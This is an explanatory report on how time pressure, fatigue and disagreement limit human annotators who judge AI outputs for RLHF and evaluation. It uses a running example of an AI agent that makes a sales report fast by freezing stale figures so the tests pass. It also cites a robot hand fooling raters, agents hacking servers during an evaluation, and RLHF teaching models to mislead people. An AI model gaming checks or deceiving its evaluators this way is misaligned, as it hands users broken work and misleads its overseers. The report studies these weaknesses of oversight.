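# Time pressure, fatigue and disagreement among human annotators of AI outputs

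## What annotators of AI outputs do and what they can miss

Companies pay annotators to compare, score, check or correct what AI models produce. The annotators' judgments, usually called labels, are used to train new models and to measure how good existing ones are. Job titles vary (search quality rater, AI trainer, LLM evaluator), but all annotators open an output, read some or all of it, and record a judgment. They may not notice when an output does what the request literally said but defeats its purpose, though people often assume they will. Whether they notice depends first on what they see, which varies a good deal between kinds of task.

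AI developers mostly buy annotation from intermediaries. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) cites a count by SOMO, a Dutch research centre, of almost 500 companies that collect and label data for AI. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 of them. Some intermediaries, like Sama in Nairobi, have employed annotators in offices, while others, like Scale AI's platform Outlier, pay contractors by the task. Mercor, a start-up that recruits professionals for this work, pays 30,000 contractors more than US$4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). According to a clause in its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, reproduced by ConductAtlas, Anthropic engages such workers for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Adversarial testing means trying to provoke a model into bad behaviour.

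The best-known way to train a model on human labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A developer collects human judgments of outputs, fits a second model (the reward model) to imitate those judgments, and then trains the first model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities. The oracle reward is what the developer wants, such as a program that works, and determining it typically takes several experts with no time limit. The human reward is the verdict of one annotator with limited time. The proxy reward is the reward model's imitation of that verdict, and only the proxy steers the training. So a fault that annotators regularly overlook passes from their labels into the proxy, and training then favours it.

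Labels also serve as an answer key. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 67,264 labels on 305 computer tasks and used them, among other things, to grade AI models acting as judges. A model judge loses marks when it disagrees with the human label, even if the human was wrong.

### The stale sales report

Suppose a company's sales report takes forty seconds to open because it adds up every sale in the database each time. A manager asks an AI agent (a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a terminal or a browser) to make the report faster. The agent saves last week's figures in a file and changes the report to read from that file. The report now opens in under a second, and it passes all the tests, which check that the page loads and that the regional figures add up to the total. But the figures are out of date and won't change as new sales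 come in.

This is a subtle perverse solution, meaning an output that satisfies the stated request or test but defeats its purpose, and that looks acceptable on an ordinary reading. It looks acceptable partly because storing results is a common and respectable way to speed up a slow page. The problem is that nothing in the code refreshes the file.

If an agent deletes a slow report instead of speeding it up, the first person to open the page will find it gone. Many of the classic cases of models exploiting a badly chosen reward are also obvious enough that annotators need little time or training to reject them. Wen and colleagues mention a boat in a computer game that circled and hit the same target repeatedly, and a summarising model that scored highly on ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a reference summary, by writing barely readable text.

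### The kinds of work

Annotation comes in tasks, which Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes as self-contained units in which a contractor evaluates, corrects or generates data.

In a comparison, an annotator sees two or more outputs for the same request and says which is better. Kirn Gill II, who rates Google search results for the vendor Telus, described this work for AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 US workers by a union and an advocacy group. He sees results for the same query from two versions of the search algorithm side by side, and ranks them by how well they meet the user's need and by the quality of the page. Others in the survey, who rate AI tools' responses, were frustrated that they could not give more nuanced feedback. Some comparisons involve much larger outputs. For *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026),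 three experienced engineers chose between pairs of evaluation plans with their code, on five dimensions, without knowing which system had produced each one. Unless the form lets annotators reject both candidates, a comparison yields a winner even when both are faulty, so if two agents have each frozen the sales figures, the annotator ends up choosing the one with the tidier page.

Annotators who score with a rubric check an output against a list of criteria instead of comparing it with another output. In Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, Foody, Mercor's chief executive, likened a rubric to an English professor's guide for grading essays. Contractors often write the rubrics as well, and AI companies use them both to teach models and to evaluate responses, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour.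 Can That Last?* (2026). In an account excerpted by Longreads (2026), a screenwriter recalled typing rubrics into a shared table and queueing on a round-the-clock video call to discuss a task with a reviewer. A plausible rubric for the sales report would cover whether the page opens within two seconds, whether every region appears, and whether the tests pass. The stale version would get full marks unless someone had thought to add a line about the figures being current, and the same omission would affect every other output scored with that rubric.

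Fact-checking means comparing an output's claims with a source. Wen and colleagues tested a simplified version in which annotators had the source on screen, a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The annotators also saw a question about the passage, two possible answers, and a model's choice with an argument for it, and they had to decide which answer was right. In ordinary work, annotators may first have to find a source, and their choice can determine the result. For example, a check against last week's printout would confirm figures that were correct then but are now out of date.

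Annotators who review code can read the program, run it, and write tests. In a pilot study, Wen and colleagues found that their annotators relied heavily on tests but wrote only 2.4 per program on average, all simple, with no large numbers or long strings as inputs. The benchmark that supplied the problems has an average of 34 tests per problem. A couple of quick tests would show that the sales report opens and adds up. To expose the fault, an annotator would have to enter a new sale and reload the page, which would occur only to someone who already suspects the stored file.

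Reviewing the record of an agent's actions, often called a trajectory, is the newest of these jobs and by far the longest. In OSWorld-Pro a trajectory averages 55 steps and can reach 149, each with a screenshot, the model's reasoning, a description of the action, and the code for the click or keystroke. For every step, the annotator marks which subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. One task takes between 5 and 20 hours. Wang and colleagues argue that reviewing trajectories matters more as agents improve, because stronger agents are better at reaching the right final state by undesirable means. They cite the recent incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked into third-party servers during an evaluation, which an annotator who saw only the final answer would miss.

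Under one of the annotators' rules, a substitute resource makes a blocked subgoal feasible only if it is a valid replacement for the original. An annotator could use this rule to object when the agent in the sales report example replaces live figures with a saved file. But the annotators also skip any task whose goal does not score five out of five for clarity and safety. "Make the report faster" doesn't state its purpose, so they could well skip it. In the remaining tasks, the literal request is close to its purpose, which leaves the least room for a perverse solution.

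Other projects reduce how much annotators have to read. The failed runs in *SearchAuditor* (2026) average 73 messages and 65,000 tokens, too much to read end to end without guidance, so Claude Opus 4.6 first proposes where the errors may be, and the annotator confirms, moves or discards each proposal. In *Counsel* (2026), annotators check errors that a model judge has flagged, with the whole record available, and the dataset contains only runs in which at least one judge flagged something. Both designs direct annotators to places that already look suspicious. An agent that serves stale figures on a fast page with passing tests may never look suspicious, in which case *Counsel* would leave out its run.

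*OSReward* (2026) had three annotators independently read every screenshot, thought and action. Their verdict stood if all three agreed, and two senior reviewers discussed each run on which they were split. Some runs are hard to judge even when read in full. Reviewers for *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) checked whether an agent's thoughts, actions and observations were consistent, and had particular difficulty with runs that began with sound reasoning, then used the wrong tool, and reached the correct outcome by coincidence. The sales report is similar in that its end looks right, so annotators lack the usual reason to go back over the middle.

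### Misses and false alarms

An annotator can go wrong in two directions. Suppose that one annotator judges 100 outputs, of which 80 are good and 20 faulty.

| | Accepts | Rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good outputs | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Faulty outputs | 8 | 12 | 20 |

The miss rate is the share of faulty outputs that the annotator accepts as good, here 8 of 20, or 40%. The false alarm rate is the share of good outputs that the annotator rejects as faulty, here 4 of 80, or 5%. The annotator judges 88 of the 100 outputs correctly, only 8 more than the 80 they would get right by accepting every output unread.

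The miss rate is an average over different kinds of faults. Suppose 12 of the 20 faulty outputs resemble the deleted report and 8 resemble the stale one. The table would look the same if the annotator caught all 12 obvious failures and missed all 8 subtle ones, which would make the miss rate 100% for subtle perverse solutions and 40% overall.

Papers on AI outputs often use "false positive" in the opposite sense from medical screening. In screening, a "positive" is a finding of disease, so a false positive is a false alarm. These papers treat "correct" as the positive class, so a false positive is a missed error. The human false positive rate that Wen and colleagues report is therefore a miss rate, which measures how often people consider an output correct when it is wrong. They counted an output as accepted only if the annotator's confidence in it was above 50%, so an undecided annotator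 counts as having rejected it. To compare the model fairly before and after RLHF, they computed the rate only on questions that it got wrong both times.

### The argument that a person would notice

Wen and colleagues explain that fooling a reward model does less harm than fooling people because humans can reject a bad output once they recognise it. Nearly all the difficulty lies in recognising it. Their explanation is a short form of the argument, which needs five premises when stated in full.

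1. The annotator has time to read the part that matters. In the sales report this is a line or two of code, or one step among fifty in the agent's record, and a task timer may be running.
2. The annotator knows enough to recognise the fault, which here means seeing what the saved file does and understanding that the manager wanted current sales.
3. The annotator is still attentive on reaching that part, whether this is the first task of the day or the sixtieth.
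4. The annotator has reason to act on a doubt. Feeling that something is off is not yet rejecting it, and the terms of the job can make approval the cheaper choice.
5. The objection survives when labels are combined, for instance when one annotator objects and two approve and the majority decides.

All five premises have to hold for the same output. If they do, the stale report gets a bad label, and training or evaluation counts against it. If each premise were true nine times in ten, independently of the others, all five would be true only 59% of the time. They are unlikely to be independent, since an annotator in a hurry is probably also tired, so the figure only illustrates how several premises can each sound reasonable and still be much less likely to all be true together.

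A defender of RLHF could argue that annotators can miss some stale reports as long as the trick earns approval less often than honest work. At the rates in the table, the trick earns approval 40% of the time. If annotators always reject an honest attempt that fails, an honest attempt that succeeds with probability *p* earns approval 0.95 × *p* of the time. Honest work therefore earns approval more often when *p* is above about 0.42, and the trick does better on harder tasks. If the miss rate for this kind of fault is nearer 100%, the trick does better on easy tasks as well.

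## How long a judgment takes and how long is allowed

Annotators can only notice faults in the parts of an output they have time to read. Three lengths of time are easy to confuse here. Time spent is how long an annotator takes over a judgment, time allowed is how long the task timer or instructions permit, and time needed is how long it would take to read and check the output properly. An annotator with a generous timer may still spend less than the time needed, in which case lengthening the timer won't help.

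### Time spent

RLHF began with judgments that took seconds. For *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each clip a second or two long, and asked which came closer to the desired behaviour. The contractors took 3 to 5 seconds per pair on average. Nobody needs much longer than that to watch two such clips, so they spent about as much time as they needed, but the time spent and the time needed can differ widely when annotators judge pages of text.

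In *JUDGMENTBENCH*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) timed 51 practising lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, as they judged AI drafts for 30 legal tasks. One task was an email telling a client what a merger agreement forbids between signing and closing. Yang and colleagues prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write drafts of each document at three levels of quality. For a given task, a lawyer either scored three drafts against a rubric or compared the same three drafts in pairs. The median time was 4.73 minutes for a rubric and 1.92 minutes for a comparison.

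The median time for a comparison is lower partly because the drafts repeat. A lawyer who has compared the first draft with the second has already read half of the next pair. At the median times, three comparisons take about 5.8 minutes and three rubrics about 14.2, so the lawyers spent a little under two minutes on each draft when comparing and nearly five when scoring.

The lawyers had no strict time limit. Yang and colleagues asked them to stay under 20 minutes per evaluation, about ten times as long as a typical comparison took, and let them stop and come back whenever they liked. However, the instructions allowed them to skim or search the longest source documents, some of which ran to over 100 pages. Forty of the lawyers came through Snorkel AI, a data company that typically paid them $100 to $150 an hour, and the rest took part through their firms' pro bono programmes.

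Comparisons took much longer in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025). Four annotators read a deliberately difficult question, a source document (a Yelp review, a news article, a Wikipedia page or an AI paper) and two long answers from a small Llama model. A plain comparison took 419 seconds, or about seven minutes. In the full protocol, the annotators also highlighted passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons for each. This took 455 seconds, only 36 more, even though they marked about five passages per answer. CH-Wang and colleagues think the difference was small because the annotators had already done the hard part, which was reading both answers and forming an opinion of them. The researchers dropped unusually long or short times to exclude breaks and distractions, but this may also have removed some slow, careful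 readings.

People also differ widely in how long they take on identical material. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students of English or psychology each read 60 pairs of short stories, about 500 words per story, and recorded six preferences per pair. Their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. The researchers kept the fastest student's labels, partly because that student was an English major and professional reader who worked at a steady pace. Leaving this student out moved the results by at most 1.9 percentage points, less than leaving out some of the slower students did. This is weak evidence that the quick judgments were good, because the students agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict and there were no right answers to check their judgments against.

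### Time allowed

The evidence on task timers comes mostly from annotators who spoke to reporters, often anonymously, and the best-known accounts concern Google's products. In early 2023 some of the people who rated Google's search results began rating chatbot answers instead. According to Search Engine Land's *Google search quality raters shift focus to chatbot response rating*, a summary of a report by Insider, they had to pick the better of two answers within a time limit of 60 seconds to several minutes. One described having "three hours of research to complete a 60-second task", and some said they ended up guessing, especially on technical subjects, because they had no time to research the answers.

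Alba (2023), in *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, reported for Bloomberg that deadlines for auditing an answer could be as short as three minutes. This figure has better support than the others because it comes from documents that Bloomberg saw. The guidelines let annotators rely on what they already knew or on a quick web search to spot misleading content, and annotators did not "need to perform a rigorous fact check" when rating helpfulness. One sample answer about Michael Jackson dated the film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988, which the guidelines classed as a minor error. Another example covered the dose of lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure, where a wrong number could do harm.

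Ed Stackhouse, who worked for the contractor Appen, told Alba that an automated system flagged annotators who took their time. Google disputed this and said Appen was responsible for performance reviews. Google also said that some annotators who worried about accuracy may have been rating tone or presentation, and that it had other ways of making the model accurate. If so, a short timer may have suited some of those tasks, but the resulting labels would be poor evidence that a person had checked the facts.

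In 2025, annotators working on Google's AI products told The Guardian and WIRED about a task timer that fell from 30 minutes to 15 and a five-minute limit on one project. Workers who do not mention Google describe similar limits. Salomons (2026), in *digital boss*, recalled tools that timed out and gave the work to someone else if he ran over. In his earlier government job, he had told his staff to double- and triple-check their work, and he thought fixed time limits were a perverse incentive for tasks that needed accuracy. An annotator who spoke to Bianet said the client had sharply cut the time per task soon after she started and withheld pay for overruns. These are all workers' accounts, and people with a grievance are more likely to talk to a reporter, so the accounts show that such limits exist but not how common they are.

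A tool that reassigns late tasks also affects whose judgments end up in the data. Suppose an annotator becomes suspicious of the stale sales report from the previous section and starts testing it. Time runs out, and the tool gives the task to someone else, who approves the report within the limit. The dataset then contains one approval and no record of the first annotator's doubts.

### Time needed

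Reading speed sets a minimum for the time a judgment needs. Brysbaert, in *How Many Words Do We Read per Minute?* (2019), pooled 190 studies and estimated that adults silently read English at an average of 238 words a minute for non-fiction and 260 for fiction. At 260 words a minute, two 500-word stories take 3 minutes and 51 seconds. Reading them in 108 seconds, the fastest student's median, would take a speed of about 556 words a minute. The student's true speed must have been higher, because the stories averaged about 534 words and the 108 seconds also included giving six preferences.

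Probably no one can read that fast and take everything in. Rayner and colleagues reviewed the research on speed reading in *So Much to Read, So Little Time* (2016) and concluded that people are unlikely to double or triple their normal speed, to between 500 and 750 words a minute, and still understand a text as well. So the fastest student was probably skimming. Skimming may be enough for a practised reader to choose between two stories, but it is a poor way to find one wrong figure in a page of correct ones.

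The lawyers' times look short as well. In half of their comparisons, one draft was at least 595 words longer than the other. The best draft for a task was typically about twice as long as the weakest, and at that ratio, if the gap is 595 words, the longer draft has nearly 1,200. Reading 1,200 words of non-fiction takes about five minutes at the average speed, and legal text probably takes longer. The lawyers typically spent 5.8 minutes on three comparisons, which is enough time to read one such draft but not three drafts and a source document.

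Checking claims takes time on top of reading. Suppose an annotator needs two minutes to search for a source, find the relevant passage and compare it with one claim in the answer. Checking a drug dose could easily take longer. The table shows what an annotator who reads 238 words a minute could do when comparing two 500-word answers within each of the time limits that Google's annotators reported.

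| Time allowed | Words read in that time | Claims checked after reading both answers |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 238 | none, reading unfinished |
| 3 minutes | 714 | none, reading unfinished |
| 5 minutes | 1,190 | none, 48 seconds left |
| 15 minutes | 3,570 | 5 |
| 30 minutes | 7,140 | 12 |

Cutting the timer from 30 minutes to 15 removes more than half of the checking time, because the reading still takes about four minutes. Many real answers are shorter than 500 words, and annotators can read two 100-word answers in under a minute, but a 60-second timer still leaves no time to look anything up. Wen and colleagues set limits of 3 and 10 minutes for the reviewers in their experiments, both within the range in the table.

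Records of agents' actions take far longer to review. At three quarters of a word per token, an average failed run in *SearchAuditor* is roughly 49,000 words long and would take almost three and a half hours to read in full.

Judging the stale sales report could take as little as three minutes, one to read the few changed lines of code and perhaps two for a test sale. But an annotator who didn't suspect the stored file might spend five minutes clicking through the regions and adding up totals that are all correct for last week.

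### What deciding sooner costs

Psychologists often model the trade-off between speed and accuracy with the drift-diffusion model. In this model, an annotator who must accept or reject an output starts out undecided. As they look at the output, evidence accumulates and pushes them towards one verdict or the other, with some random noise. The drift rate, *v*, is the average push towards the correct verdict per unit of time. The annotator decides once the accumulated evidence reaches either of two bounds, each at a distance *a* from the starting point. A hurried annotator has a smaller *a* than a careful one, and so decides on less evidence.

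If the noise has size 1, the model gives:

error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2*av*))

mean decision time = (*a* / *v*) × tanh(*av*)

Here tanh is a standard function that rises from 0 towards 1 as *av* grows. The units of time are arbitrary, so only the ratios between times are meaningful. With *v* = 1, lowering the bound from 1 to 0.5 cuts the mean time from 0.76 to 0.23 and raises the error rate from 12% to 27%.

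Hurrying annotators can benefit whoever buys the labels. The hurried annotator makes more than twice as many errors per label but finishes more than three times as many labels in the same period, and so produces about 2.7 times as many correct ones. A company that wants a large dataset and expects the errors to average out has a reason to keep timers short. The size of the benefit depends on *v*.

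| Evidence in view | *v* | Errors at *a* = 1 | Mean time | Errors at *a* = 0.5 | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly favours the right verdict | 2 | 2% | 0.48 | 12% | 0.19 |
| Somewhat favours the right verdict | 1 | 12% | 0.76 | 27% | 0.23 |
| Favours neither verdict | 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Favours the wrong verdict | −1 | 88% | 0.76 | 73% | 0.23 |

When *v* is zero, the annotator is guessing, and more time doesn't make the guess more accurate. (The formula for the time divides by zero here, but its value approaches *a*² as *v* approaches zero.) *v* may be zero for an annotator who doesn't understand the code they are judging.

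When *v* is negative, taking more care makes the verdict worse. A subtle perverse solution can make *v* negative, because most of what an annotator sees was made to satisfy the request. With the stale sales report, each additional check of the speed, the tests or the totals gives the annotator another reason to approve it.

OpenAI described a real case in its 2017 post about the work with video clips. A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. This fooled the people comparing the clips. Watching for longer would not have helped them much, because the camera angle hid the gap. The researchers addressed the problem by adding lines to the scene that made depth easier to judge.

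The model is only a rough guide to how people review text. Ratcliff and McKoon, in *The Diffusion Decision Model* (2008), advised using it only for decisions made in a single stage and in less than about a second and a half, such as whether a string of letters is a word. It assumes that evidence arrives at a steady average rate, but in a document or a program, most of the text may be irrelevant to the fault and one line may be decisive. An annotator who stops early may never reach that line. Someone who reads 1,000 words from the beginning and stops after three minutes has covered 714 of them. If the decisive sentence is equally likely to be anywhere, they miss it 29% of the time, however well they understood what they read. An annotator can also change the evidence by doing something new, such as entering a test sale, which would turn a negative *v* into a strongly positive one.

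Experiments that change only the time available give more direct evidence. In *Fake News, Fast and Slow* (2020), Bago, Rand and Pennycook had participants judge each news headline twice, first against a short deadline while remembering a pattern of dots, and then with no time limit. Participants believed false headlines less the second time, but their belief in true ones did not fall. In the terms used here, extra time lowered the miss rate and left the false alarm rate about the same. Headlines are an easy case, though, because they take seconds to read and participants could judge many of them from what they already knew.

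Yang and colleagues compared faster and slower evaluations without varying the time limit. Lawyers preferred the draft of higher intended quality in 70.8% of comparisons that took at least the median time and in 64.9% of faster ones. For rubrics the difference was negligible (54.4% against 53.7%). Since the lawyers set their own pace, the slower comparisons may have come from more conscientious people or from pairs that were easier to tell apart.

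### When one answer is plainly better

Annotators can often judge an answer after a quick look. In Alba's report, someone asked a chatbot for the best words to make from the letters k, e, g, a, o, g and w. The chatbot listed "wagon" once and then "WOKE" 42 times. Any annotator could reject this answer in a few seconds. In the model, reaching an error rate of 12% takes a quarter as long for a pair of answers with *v* = 2 as for a pair with *v* = 1.

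Quick judgments can also be useful even when they are individually unreliable. In Yang and colleagues' data, a single comparison favoured the better draft only 66.9% of the time. But pooling the comparisons for each task produced a ranking of the three quality levels close to the intended one, with an average rank correlation of 0.908, where 1 would be a perfect match. Pooled rubric scores had a correlation of only 0.150, although the rubrics had taken more than twice as long. So a developer who wants to know which of two models generally writes better memos may do well to collect many quick comparisons.

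The lawyers may have been responding partly to length, since the better draft was also the longer one in 99.3% of the original pairs. To test this, Yang and colleagues asked 12 of the lawyers back for 300 more comparisons. Each paired an excellent draft that the lawyer had judged before with a new, longer draft of lower intended quality. The excellent drafts won 43.7% of these comparisons, down from 70.3% the first time. Some of the longer drafts may have been better, since extra length can mean extra analysis. But Yang and colleagues also suggest that comparisons may have been quick partly because lawyers relied on shortcuts such as favouring the longer draft.

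Pooling judgments doesn't remove an error that most annotators share. If each annotator is slightly more likely to choose the wrong draft than the right one, collecting more judgments makes the wrong ranking more certain. In the model, this shared error is again a negative *v*.

The chatbot's list also includes "wagon", which is wrong because there is no n among the seven letters. This fault is much easier to overlook than the repetition. Missing it does no harm here, because the repetition is already enough to fail the answer. But in a list of 43 different words, an annotator who has a minute could easily miss one impossible word.

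In some cases, the answer that seems obvious is wrong. Suppose one agent fixes a slow sales report so that it opens in three seconds with current figures, while another makes it open in under one second by freezing last week's figures. An annotator who tries both pages would probably choose the frozen report within a few seconds and have little reason to think the choice needed more time.

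## What agreement measures and why annotators disagree

Most labels have no answer key, so developers often give the same output to two annotators and count how often their labels match. A high match rate doesn't guarantee careful work, because mistakes that both annotators make don't lower it. For example, two annotators who both choose the frozen sales report because it opens faster will still agree.

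### Agreement rate and kappa

The agreement rate is the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. Some of it is luck, since two people tossing coins over a two-way choice would match half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for the luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two annotators would match if each kept their usual mix of labels but assigned them at random. Suppose two annotators agree on 73% of comparisons, roughly the rate in the early RLHF projects, and each picks the left-hand output half the time. Chance agreement is then 50%, and kappa is (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.46. A kappa of 0 means agreement at the chance level, and 1 means perfect agreement.

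Adding options lowers chance agreement. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), the researchers compared four texts at a time and agreed with each other about 60% of the time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that random choices among four texts would match only 25% of the time. If all four positions are equally popular, kappa is 0.47, practically the same as for the earlier 73% agreement.

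Chance agreement rises when most items get the same label. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), two reviewers judged whether models' answers to Brazilian university entrance questions met each criterion in a rubric. They agreed on 94.5% of 200 criteria, but kappa was 0.820. Those two numbers imply a chance agreement of 69%, as expected when about four in five criteria get the same mark. The imbalance was greater in SummEval, a collection of human judgments on machine-written news summaries. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that 89% of SummEval's scores for factual consistency were 5 out of 5. Two people assigning scores at random in those proportions would agree 80% of the time.

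Kappa can also make good annotators look poor. The annotator in the first section's table was right 88% of the time. If a second annotator had the same miss and false alarm rates and made errors independently, the two would agree on 82.8% of outputs, but their kappa would be only 0.36.

When labels lie on an ordered scale, plain kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as no better than a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa charges more for larger gaps:

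weighted kappa = 1 − (observed cost of disagreement / cost expected by chance)

Weighted kappa usually penalizes a disagreement by the square of the distance between the two ratings, so on a five-point scale a gap of one step counts a sixteenth as much as a gap of four. For *UDHRBench* (2026), two annotators classed 270 model answers about human rights as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned. They agreed on 81.9% of them, with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.801. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha extend the correction for chance agreement to more than two annotators.

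Ties complicate all of these measures. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two annotators comparing AI-generated research ideas reached the same verdict 44.0% of the time and picked opposite winners 10% of the time. In the remaining 46%, only one of them called a tie. A researcher could honestly report agreement of 44% or 90%, depending on whether those cases count as disagreement. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) gave half a point when only one annotator chose a tie.

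### From agreement to accuracy

Accuracy is the share of labels that are right. Where nobody knows the right answers, it is tempting to work backwards from agreement. Suppose two annotators each pick the better output with probability *p*, and their errors are independent. They match when both are right or both are wrong, so:

agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

Setting this to 0.73 gives a *p* of about 0.84. On these assumptions, people who disagree more than a quarter of the time are each right about five times in six. (A *p* of 0.16 solves the equation too. Agreement alone can't distinguish two people who are usually right from two who are usually wrong.)

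The answer changes if some comparisons are harder than others. Suppose 46% of the comparisons are easy and everyone gets them right, while everyone guesses on the other 54%. Two annotators then agree on all the easy ones and half the hard ones, which again makes 73%, but each is right only 73% of the time.

Shared mistakes are a worse problem, because they push agreement up. Suppose 2% of outputs contain a fault, such as stale figures, that every annotator misses, and the other 98% are as before. The annotators all agree on that 2%, so overall agreement rises from 73.0% to 73.5%, but actual accuracy falls from 83.9% to 82.2%. Someone who applied the formula to the new agreement rate would conclude that accuracy had risen slightly, to 84.3%.

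Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a real mistake of this kind. They had told Anthropic's annotators that lying isn't helpful and that they should reward only honest answers, but the annotators still often preferred answers containing web addresses that didn't work. Clicking a link would show that it is dead, but two annotators who don't click will agree that the answer with a source is better.

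*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) includes two similar-looking explanations of a linear graph, which here means a set of points joined in a single line. The long answer correctly gives each endpoint one connection and every other point two. The short answer gives every point two, which describes a closed loop and contradicts its own example. In an earlier project, 25 annotators gave the correct answer an average score of 3.20 out of 5 and the wrong one 3.92. They also agreed more closely about the wrong answer, with a standard deviation of 0.74, compared with 1.26 for the correct one. Many of them may just have liked a short answer, but they either missed the error or didn't think it mattered much.

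### The same annotator a second time

Self-consistency is how often an annotator gives the same label when shown the same item again. Testing it takes care because people may remember what they chose. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity*, which collected ratings of how similar two answers were, put at least 12 other items between a pair and its repeat and swapped the left and right answers. In a test of preferences, the swap would also reveal anyone who habitually picks the left answer.

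*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) retested preferences after a longer gap. Participants compared two answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT, one written with access to their personal details and one without. Three days later, ten of them rejudged some of the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). They repeated their choice in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%) where they had first called one answer much better, and in 17 of 29 (58.6%) where they had called it slightly better.

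The samples are small, and the gap between 73.9% and 58.6% could be chance. A participant who switched to "about the same" also counted as inconsistent, so 68% is a little less bad than it would be on a forced choice. Still, nobody is better placed than these participants to judge which answer they would prefer. If people with the same tastes are each this inconsistent, they will disagree with each other about as often.

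An annotator can be consistent and still be wrong. For example, an annotator who never thinks to enter a test sale will approve a stale sales report on Monday and again on Thursday.

### Agreement figures since 2019

In the 2019 project, the researchers agreed with the annotators Scale AI supplied only 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another, where chance was 25%. In response, Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, worked much more closely with their annotators, training them on shared examples, answering questions in a chat room, holding office hours and dismissing the weakest performers. On one subset of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, annotators then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

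Researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest. After discussing a comparison, they agreed about 95% of the time. Discussion can spread both good observations and confident mistakes, and the 95% figure doesn't distinguish between them.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI screened the annotators who produced the model's training data, partly on how well they handled sensitive requests, and they agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group who took no screening test agreed 77.3% of the time. The screened group agreed less, which is one reason not to treat a higher agreement rate as a sign of better work.

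Bai and colleagues spot-checked annotators' writing instead of selecting them for agreement, on the theory that good writers would judge well. They hoped that variety would make up for noise. The researchers and annotators agreed on about 63% of roughly 320 comparisons, though the researchers suspected that these were harder than a representative sample.

Agreement on ordinary chatbot answers was low in two larger datasets. MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs of answers that three to five annotators scored for helpfulness. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, used the individual labels to calculate quadratic weighted kappas of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Two of the four annotators on each MultiPref comparison are specialists, and even they disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time,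 according to Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*.

Judgments about an assistant's manner can be just as unstable. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 annotators assessed 900 answers for how well the assistant supported the user's agency. The alpha between one annotator and the average of the others was 0.320. The researchers tended to side with the AI judge when they examined cases where it and the annotators disagreed, and they suspected that the annotators had lacked knowledge or time.

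Annotators tend to agree more when the questions are narrower. *RMB* (2024) had students compare answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the students agreed more about harmlessness. *Safe RLHF* (2023) also separated the two. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), annotators reached moderate agreement when comparing dementia-care dialogues in which an AI agent acts as the caregiver. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three annotators followed a strict protocol with four points of comparison. All three gave the same label on 70 of 100 items, and each gave a different label on only 5.

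*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports the highest figure, an average correlation of 0.967 among nine annotators' scores on 300 model answers. Correlation measures whether scores rise and fall together, and it is higher when a set contains both very good and very bad answers. Figures in the table below can't be ranked against each other if they are in different units.

| Year | Source | Task | Measure | Value |
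|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Ziegler and colleagues | Choosing among four texts | Agreement, researchers with each other | about 60% |
| 2020 | Stiennon and colleagues | Comparing summaries | Agreement between annotators | 72–73% |
| 2022 | Ouyang and colleagues | Ranking answers to customers' requests | Agreement between annotators | 72.6% screened, 77.3% unscreened |
| 2022 | Bai and colleagues | Comparing chatbot replies | Agreement of annotators with researchers | about 63% |
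| 2023 | *Safe RLHF* | Comparing answers | Agreement between annotators | 61.65% overall preference, 69.00% helpfulness, 66.53% safety |
| 2023 | *How Far Can Camels Go?* | Accepting or comparing answers | Agreement, ties worth half in comparisons | 84% accepting, 72% comparing |
| 2024 | *RMB* | Comparing answers | Agreement between annotators | 70% helpfulness, 86% harmlessness |
| 2025 | Zhang and colleagues | MultiPref comparisons | Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.268 |
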